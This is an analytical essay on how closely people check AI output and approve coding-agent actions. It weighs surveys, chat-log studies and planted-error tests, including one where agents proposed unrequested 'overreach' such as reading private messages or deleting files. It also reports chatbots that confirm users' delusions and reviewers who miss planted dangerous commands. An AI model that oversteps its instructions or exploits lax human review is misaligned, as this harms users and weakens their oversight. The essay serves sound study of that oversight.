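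The shares for single types of action were much lower, ranging from 21% for letting the agent read passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for letting it use the internet, outside services or connected tools. Combining seven types raises the figure for the same reason that a rate per session exceeds a rate per command. If the share were 21% for every type and the habits were independent, 81% of developers would have at least one (1 − 0.79⁷). The actual figure is 64%, so the same developers must tend to approve several types freely.

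The lower share for sensitive files suggests that developers pay some attention to the stakes. But reading a prompt takes a few cents' worth of a developer's time, and a leaked password could cost thousands of dollars, so the 21% probably includes a good deal of over-delegation, unless many of those files held only test passwords. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they treat their figures as a measure of reported habits, not of mistakes.

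Developers who are careful with code aren't necessarily careful with permissions. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. The difference is not statistically significant (p = .383), but the sample is too small to show that the two groups behave alike. If the true rate for the other developers is 67%, the 95% interval for the odds ratio (0.41 to 1.42) corresponds to a rate between about 45% and 74% for those who review code carefully.

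Developers who inspect *diffs*, the line-by-line lists of what changed, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. This was one of only a few links they found among the 76 they tested, though they corrected for the number of tests.

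Developers who knew about the dangers of agents weren't more cautious. Of the 147 who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. Heavier use, which could lead people both to hear about more incidents and to approve more actions, seems to explain little of this difference. The odds ratio fell only from 3.02 to 2.76 when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they had joined the survey.

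Cause and effect could also run the other way, because developers who approve actions freely are more likely to have an incident of their own to report. Differences in candour could contribute too, since respondents who want to look careful may play down both their own lax approvals and the bad practices they have seen. The survey can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that warning developers about incidents is useless or makes them careless.

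The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often for six of the seven types. This looks alarming because *L* is so large, though a developer of medical software may confine the agent to a test copy and review the finished code separately.

Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which is closer to over-delegation. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more mentally demanding were somewhat more likely to agree. This fits the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort.

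### From 583 submissions to 203 responses

Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two thirds of the responses they received. They recruited developers through social media posts and referrals (mainly on LinkedIn) and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Developers from either source could earn $6 for a valid response.

| Responses left after each step | Social media and referrals | Prolific | Total |
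|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 492 | 91 | 583 |
| Fixed rules | 379 | 82 | 461 |
| Time limit | 128 | 82 | 210 |
| Manual review | 124 | 79 | 203 |

The fixed rules removed incomplete responses, duplicates, people who failed an attention check and five submissions that identified themselves as bots or language models. The time limit removed far more. In a pilot, the median respondent took 24 minutes. Completion times in the social media group formed two clusters, and a statistical model put the boundary between them at about 13 minutes. Wu and colleagues dropped the 251 people in that group who finished faster. They kept 87% of the Prolific responses but only 25% of the others.

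Most of the fast responses were probably junk from people or bots trying to get a gift card, but some may have come from real developers in a hurry. People who rush through a survey may also rush through permission prompts. If so, using a time limit to exclude fast responses made developers look more careful than they are.

Any junk responses left in the sample would have the opposite effect. Someone who answers at random on a five-point scale picks one of the top two points 40% of the time, so they have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in seven questions (1 − 0.6⁷). If a tenth of the final sample had answered this way, the true share among the rest would be about 60% instead of 64%. Random answers also make differences between groups look smaller, so they could have hidden a real gap between careful code reviewers and everyone else.

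(One of the seven responses that failed the manual review had an open-ended answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". The respondent had apparently pasted in a chatbot's reply without reading it, in a survey about whether people check what AI does for them.)

The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups of respondents, so the time limit is less likely to have produced them. But the respondents weren't a random sample, and screening can't make them representative. About 64% lived in the United States, 79% used Claude Code and half used agents every day. The survey describes active users of coding agents who were willing to spend about 25 minutes on a questionnaire.

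### "Read carefully" and "pay close attention"

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Respondents could choose several answers, so the share who said they skim, approve by default or do both is between 34% and 54%.

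Elsewhere in the same questionnaire, 70.1% (75 people) said they pay close attention to permission requests. Since 51 said they read them carefully, at least 24 people claimed to pay close attention without claiming to read carefully. They may have meant that they look closely at risky requests and approve the rest with little scrutiny. But it is also easier to claim in good faith a virtue like paying attention than a specific act like reading carefully.

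The 107 exclude eight people who said they had not noticed agents asking for permission. Some may work in bypass mode and never see a prompt, and others may click through prompts without registering them. The least attentive users were therefore the most likely to skip the questions about attention. If none of the eight read requests carefully, the 47.7% would drop to 44.3%.

Of the 107 survey respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another often approved requests without much thought because of deadlines. Becoming less careful can be reasonable if experience shows that an agent rarely makes mistakes, and 31.8% of survey respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

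Respondents also said they adjust their scrutiny to the risk. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 82% said they are more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. This is roughly what people should do under the inequality. If they do behave this way, many of the requests they skim don't need closer checking.

The table compares the questions. The first two rows give the printed wording, and the others paraphrase the items.

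| Question or statement | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" (Gillespie and colleagues) | Employees who use AI | 66% at least rarely, 42% at least sometimes |
| "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it" (Gillespie and colleagues) | Employees who use AI | 56% most of the time or always |
| Approving seven types of action without close review (Wu and colleagues) | 203 developers | 64% often for at least one type, 21% to 36% for each |
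| Sometimes approving code they don't fully understand (Wu and colleagues) | Developers in the same survey | 50% agree |
| Reading permission requests carefully (Salerno and colleagues) | 107 practitioners | 47.7% |
| Approving permission requests by default (Salerno and colleagues) | 107 practitioners | 20.6% |
| Paying close attention to permission requests (Salerno and colleagues) | 107 practitioners | 70.1% |

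The share of developers who approve actions without much review is a fifth or 64%, depending on the row. Much of the gap comes from the wording. Someone who reads every request except those for internet access counts towards the 64% but has no reason to say they approve by default. Someone who skims every request doesn't approve by default either, even though they review nothing closely.

None of these items asks "Did you check this time?" about a randomly chosen use, so none of them estimates *u* directly.

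### Why people misreport their own checking

People like to appear careful, even in an anonymous survey, and this bias makes over-delegation look rarer than it is. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may understate careless use of AI for this reason. Xu and colleagues suspect the same bias in the researchers they surveyed.

The size of the bias probably depends on how researchers ask. Almost half of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they understood what their agents do only partly or not at all, but 73% of their survey respondents claimed full understanding. The comparison is weak because the two samples differ, but it is harder to keep up a claim of full understanding through a 30-minute conversation than to tick a box.

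Survey answers also depend on memory. Someone who runs 20 sessions a month with 50 commands each has to sum up 1,000 decisions in a single word such as "often". Most of those decisions took a second or two and had no consequences, so there is little to remember. People may judge by a few vivid cases or by how careful they think they are. Their estimates could be too high or too low. For example, a developer who remembers one reckless approval may overestimate how often it happens.

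Developers can badly misjudge even larger, more noticeable effects of AI on their work. Becker and colleagues (2025) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had sped them up. People who misjudge how long their work took may well also misjudge how closely they looked at a command three weeks ago.

Surveys about AI also attract people who like using it. Salerno and colleagues relied on unpaid volunteers from their professional networks, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar sites, and acknowledge that people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. Such a sample gives a poor estimate of how many people have a habit, but it may give a better estimate of how often the habit occurs across all uses of AI, because enthusiasts account for a large share of use.

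Payment brings in people who are less interested in the subject, which makes enthusiasts less overrepresented but also rewards rushing. Open recruitment with a gift card seems riskier than a paid panel. All 251 responses that Wu and colleagues rejected for speed came through social media and referrals rather than Prolific, where members have accounts to protect.

Sponsors can influence which results people hear about, even without changing the data. KPMG's member firms advise companies on managing AI, and Gillespie and colleagues recommend that companies invest in training and governance. The university team states that it did the research independently, and it published the full breakdown, which shows that the 66% includes "rarely" answers. But the executive summary features the 66% and omits the 56% who usually verify. A company that sells checking tools would also have reason to prefer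 the higher figure, while one that sells AI to lawyers, like Clio, has reason to prefer a low one. Readers can best guard against this selective reporting by checking the exact question and the full set of answers.

### Checks that are visible in a chat

Chat logs avoid the problems of memory and self-image. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot website. It included only conversations with several exchanges. A language model judged whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours at least once in a conversation.

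Users checked facts or claims that mattered in 8.7% of the conversations. They questioned the chatbot's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out that it might lack context in 20.3%. The 8.7% is far lower than the 56% of employees who say they usually verify accuracy, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean that most of those employees are exaggerating.

But most ways of checking an answer don't appear in the chat. A user can search the web, run the code, ask a colleague or compare the answer with what they already know. Anthropic acknowledges that its method misses all of these. If users checked something in 56% of conversations and one check in six was visible in the chat, about 9% of logged conversations would show a check. The log is therefore consistent with the survey but doesn't confirm it.

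The denominator also includes conversations with nothing to check, such as requests for a birthday poem or a list of cat names. If only half of the conversations contained a claim worth checking, the rate of visible checks among those would be about 17%.

Other features of the study could make users look more careful than they are. A conversation counts if the user checked one claim, even if they accepted 20 others unchecked. The sample also leaves out people who asked one question, took the answer and left, and few of them would have counted as checking because a visible check nearly always needs a second message. Some of the behaviours counted as checks are also weak, such as asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning, which may fail to catch an invented fact, as it did for the lawyers in *Mata*.

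Anthropic reports that most behaviours varied by 1 to 5 percentage points from day to day. That variation is small for a behaviour found in 86% of conversations, but for one found in 8.7%, a change of 3 points is about a third of its rate. Stable results also don't show that the language model classified the conversations correctly, because it could make the same mistake every day.

Users did less visible checking when the chatbot produced an *artifact*, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

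| Share of conversations in which the user… | With an artifact (1,209) | Without (8,621) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

Anthropic's researchers compared conversations that had an artifact with conversations that didn't, and these differ in many ways. They did not measure polish, although The Decoder reported the result as evidence that users check less the more polished the output looks. Anthropic suggests polish as one possible explanation. It also suggests that facts may matter less in such tasks, or that users may test artifacts outside the conversation.

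The difference in fact-checking is too large to be sampling error, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points. But it could arise even if people checked equally often with and without an artifact. Suppose users check the result in 30% of all conversations. If 31% of their checks are visible when there is no artifact and 18% are visible when there is one, the rates in the log will be almost exactly 9.2% and 5.5%. Checks of artifacts are plausibly less visible because people usually check a program by running it, which the log may not record.

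### Conversations that could mislead the user

In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm rather than for checks on AI output. They searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. They call these effects *disempowerment*, and they mostly measured the *potential* for it, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believes or does afterwards.

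Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example is a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion that the government is following them. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reported the one-in-1,300 figure as signs of reality distortion, omitting the word "potential". Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user's view of reality had actually become distorted in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100.

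The category closest to over-delegation is *action distortion*, in which users hand over decisions that depend on their values. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the chatbot's messages word for word. Some users later regretted messages they had sent and felt the words weren't their own. Signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600.

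That figure doesn't measure how often people over-delegate, because someone who sends a suggested message unchanged may have read it carefully and liked it. A user who regrets a message counts only if they return to the same conversation and mention it, so Sharma and colleagues think their estimate is probably a lower bound. Like incident lists, the estimate covers only cases where something went wrong and somebody left a record of it. The study also excludes most technical conversations, where unchecked code or figures could cause harm without threatening anyone's values.

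Classification errors could matter a lot at such low rates. The language model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a rating of "severe" instead of "moderate" as agreement. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about 0.05% of conversations, or two thirds of the 0.076%.

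The differences between topics are larger and less likely to come from such errors. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but in under 1% of those about software. A single rate for all chatbot use would hide this variation. It would also depend heavily on how many users were programmers, since software made up about 40% of the conversations.

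In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who are happy with an answer have little reason to check it or to remember later that they didn't. Satisfaction ratings are therefore poor evidence that people rely on AI sensibly, and surveys may also miss cases where they don't.

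### Asking about one conversation

A survey and a log could offset some of each other's weaknesses if they covered the same uses. A chatbot company could pick conversations at random and, a day later, ask each user whether they used a particular answer and what, if anything, they did to check it first. Sampling conversations instead of people would weight users by how much they use the chatbot. The question would also cover checks made outside the chat, and users would remember one day much more easily than a month.

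If 25% of 1,000 replies described an unchecked use, sampling error would be under three percentage points either way. Nonresponse would be a bigger problem, because people who skip checks may also skip surveys. But the company could compare the conversations of people who replied with those of people who didn't, which an ordinary survey can't do. It could also estimate from each conversation what was at stake, and so begin to separate over-delegation from cases where skipping the check was reasonable.

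## Tests with planted errors

Logs and surveys rarely show which requests deserved approval. Researchers can supply that information by planting errors. They insert a request or a piece of advice they know is bad and see who objects. The *catch rate* is the share of planted errors that reviewers stop.

Planting errors also avoids a weakness of counting court cases and incidents, which leaves out errors nobody noticed, because the researchers know about every error they planted. But a catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people refuse harmless requests. Someone who refuses half of all requests at random would have a catch rate of about 50% without reading any of them.

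### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

The largest of these tests comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

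Only 143 testers refused the commands, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in the late group. If it was 100, 5% would be five people, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

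Anthropic also didn't publish how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of them, to match the 97% approval rate in ordinary use, they would have been about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. After 50 prompts, they would have been less than twice as likely, which is close to what we would expect if they weren't reading the prompts at all.

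It is uncertain how far the 13.6% applies to developers at work, and there are biases in both directions. The testers had nothing of their own at risk. In a throwaway environment *L* is close to zero, so a tester could recognise a dangerous command and still reasonably approve it to get on with the task. A developer with a live database has much more reason to refuse. The test counted refusals, but interviews afterwards would have shown how many testers noticed the danger and didn't care.

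On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while a real dangerous command may look routine. Developers on a familiar project may spot an odd command more easily than test participants working on an unfamiliar one, but they may also have stopped checking.

A low figure for human reviewers also helped Anthropic justify its new default. Anthropic's count is probably sound, but this interest could have influenced its choice of commands and setting, and it didn't list the commands. The test is good evidence that a permission prompt doesn't guarantee that people check the command, but much weaker evidence that developers stop one dangerous command in seven.

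### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant proposed reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

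One group of 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and only about 6% of the necessary actions, so they were clearly reading the requests. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. 88% allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

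In a second group of 44 people, an automated reviewer approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach.

The remaining 35 people wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreach requests, or 67%. In total, 148 of the group's 245 overreach actions went ahead, including the 133 they had approved.

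Salerno and colleagues say in their summary of the experiment that people explicitly approved most of the overreach. That is true of the group with rules, which approved 133 of 245 overreach actions (54%), but across all three groups people approved 371 of 791 (47%).

It isn't clear why the people with rules approved more. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so the answers came from more permissive participants. But even counting automatic blocks and approvals, 60% of overreach went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan warns that the comparison can't identify the cause.

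Approving overreach is also not always a mistake. A user who never asked for a $12 travel insurance policy may be glad to accept one. Yan scored actions by whether the assigned task called for them, which is a clear standard but doesn't show whether the user would regret them. The participants were also spending imaginary money and exposing someone else's imaginary messages. The experiment therefore measures how often people hold an assistant to its instructions, which is related to over-delegation but broader.

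### Dangers that the prompt doesn't show

A reviewer can read a prompt carefully and still miss the danger if the prompt doesn't contain the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices.

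Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In two thirds of the unsafe requests, the danger depended on earlier steps. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. Another group, who saw the exact action, the user's original instruction and a statement of the earlier steps' combined effect, approved 24% of the unsafe requests and 86% of the safe ones.

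Most of the improvement came from the information itself. Volunteers who saw the same facts as a plain list of events approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and the remaining difference between the two formats could be due to chance.

Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the full display and 16 with the conventional prompt. At $100 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 47 cents. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, the full display is worth the extra time when an unsafe action would cost more than about $1,500. This estimate doesn't account for safe requests that people wrongly refuse.

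Uninformative prompts also appear in reports of real failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, a prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Reading such a prompt more slowly wouldn't help, so approving it reflects a flaw in the prompt as much as a mistake by the user.

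| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused | Other requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain, full display | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% | Not published |

These catch rates range from 14% to 76%, so no single figure describes how well people review an agent's requests. The tests differ in who took part, the stakes, the kind of danger and how often it appeared, and any of these differences could explain much of the spread.

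### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have run similar tests with professionals who are experts in the task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

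| Radiologists' experience | Correct scores, right suggestion | Correct scores, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still scored fewer than half of those images correctly. Deference to the AI explains only part of the drop, because right suggestions also help readers who would otherwise have made a mistake. The figures in the middle column are therefore probably higher than the radiologists would have achieved alone. Comparing the results with unaided reading would show how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

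Ten correct answers in a row are also a reason to trust an adviser, so a radiologist who deferred on the eleventh image was using the evidence she had. But a wrong score can mean a missed cancer, and when *L* is that large, even a small chance of error justifies examining the image independently.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial of doctors making diagnoses with ChatGPT-4o. The doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult its advice. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, doctors in the control group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those who received faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The newsletter attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*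 makes clear that the trial compared wrong advice with error-free advice. The result is a difference in accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, which is a catch rate.

### Habituation and rare targets

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test looks like *habituation*, in which people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence, as when they stop hearing a clock tick. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. Habituation differs from deciding to trust the agent, because the person never decides to stop reading, and from fatigue, which a break should cure.

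In ordinary work, it is hard to tell whether reviewers approve more agent-written code because the code has improved or because they read it less closely. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose, with 52% of their 400 reviewers becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so. The rise tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it tracked the date. This is some evidence against the explanation that the code improved, since a better model arrives on the same day for everybody. The separation is imperfect, because experience and the date rise together for someone who reviews at a steady pace. A planted error would settle the question, because a reviewer who still reads closely should keep catching it however good the rest of the code has become.

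People also miss rare things more often, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search artificial baggage images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

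The prevalence effect can occur even when people are neither bored nor careless. When *p* is low, a shorter search is often the right choice, even though it leads to more misses. A shorter search becomes over-delegation only when it is too short for the stakes, as could easily happen when screening suitcases for bombs.

The effect matters for planted-error tests because most of them contain far more errors than real work does. Half the requests Hossain's volunteers saw were unsafe, so they would soon have learned to look for them. Nearly a third of Dratsch's later suggestions were wrong. Other things being equal, the same people would probably catch a smaller share of errors in their daily work. Anthropic's test, with its single planted command, is closer to ordinary conditions in this respect, which may be one reason its catch rate is so much lower.

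### Fictional threats in real work

Airport security has long had to measure how well people spot things that almost never appear. Hardly any passengers carry a bomb, so a screener's record of real finds is very weak evidence of her vigilance. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener doesn't know which threats are fictional until the software notifies her that she has caught or missed one.

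Planting threats during ordinary shifts measures how often screeners catch them under real conditions, including queues and boredom. It also makes threats less rare and gives screeners regular feedback, both of which should improve the performance being measured.

A company could do the same with a coding agent by showing a fake dangerous command in place of a harmless one, then running the harmless one if the user approves. If 1,000 developers each saw 100 prompts a day and one prompt in 500 contained a planted command, the company would get 200 tests a day, or 1,000 in a working week. That is enough to measure a catch rate near 14% to within about two percentage points. The developers would be working on their own projects with their own data at risk, which would remove the main weakness of Anthropic's study.

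The planted errors would have to resemble real dangers. Screeners can become good at spotting the fake guns in the software's library without getting better at finding unfamiliar devices, and developers might learn to spot only one style of fake command. Some users would also resent the deception or start dismissing real dangers as tests.

### From a catch rate to dangerous approvals

A catch rate shows what happens *when* a dangerous request appears. To work out how often a user approves one, we also need to know how often they appear. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, which is within the "dozens or hundreds" that Anthropic says users face, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the expected number of dangerous approvals per day is

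100 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.136) = 0.0864

or about one every 12 days. The share of dangerous prompts in this example is invented, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumptions that reading a prompt costs 14 cents and catches 60% of dangerous commands.

| Share of prompts that are dangerous | Days between dangerous approvals, 13.6% caught | Days between dangerous approvals, 60% caught | Loss above which reading is worthwhile |
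|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 | $23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 25 | $230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 116 | 250 | $2,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,157 | 2,500 | $23,000 |

Raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 60% roughly doubles the time between dangerous approvals, while moving from the top row of the table to the bottom multiplies it by 1,000. Habituation makes little difference when the catch rate is already as low as 13.6%. If the catch rate fell to 5% for the whole day, the developer in the example would approve a dangerous command every 10.5 days instead of every 12.

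There is little evidence about which row is realistic. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions included an action that the automated check refused. If every session has four turns of five to 12 actions each, and the sessions with a refusal had only one, the check refused about one action in 200 to 480. Some of the refused actions were presumably harmless, and the check will have missed some dangerous ones. Many dangerous commands do no damage, because they run in a container or somebody has a backup.

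We also can't work out what share of prompts people leave unread from the catch rate alone. If people approve everything they don't read, the catch rate is the share of prompts they read multiplied by the chance that they refuse a dangerous command after reading it. Anthropic's testers would have read 13.6% of their prompts if that chance is 100%, and about 23% if it is 60%. They could also have read every prompt and refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, either because they failed to recognise the danger or because they didn't mind it in a test environment.

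Even the share of prompts that go unread isn't the base rate of over-delegation, because some prompts aren't worth reading. A developer who reads no prompts has a catch rate of zero whether one in 1,000 commands is dangerous or one in 10,000. But if a dangerous command would cost $1,000 on average, she over-delegates on every prompt in the first case and on none in the second.
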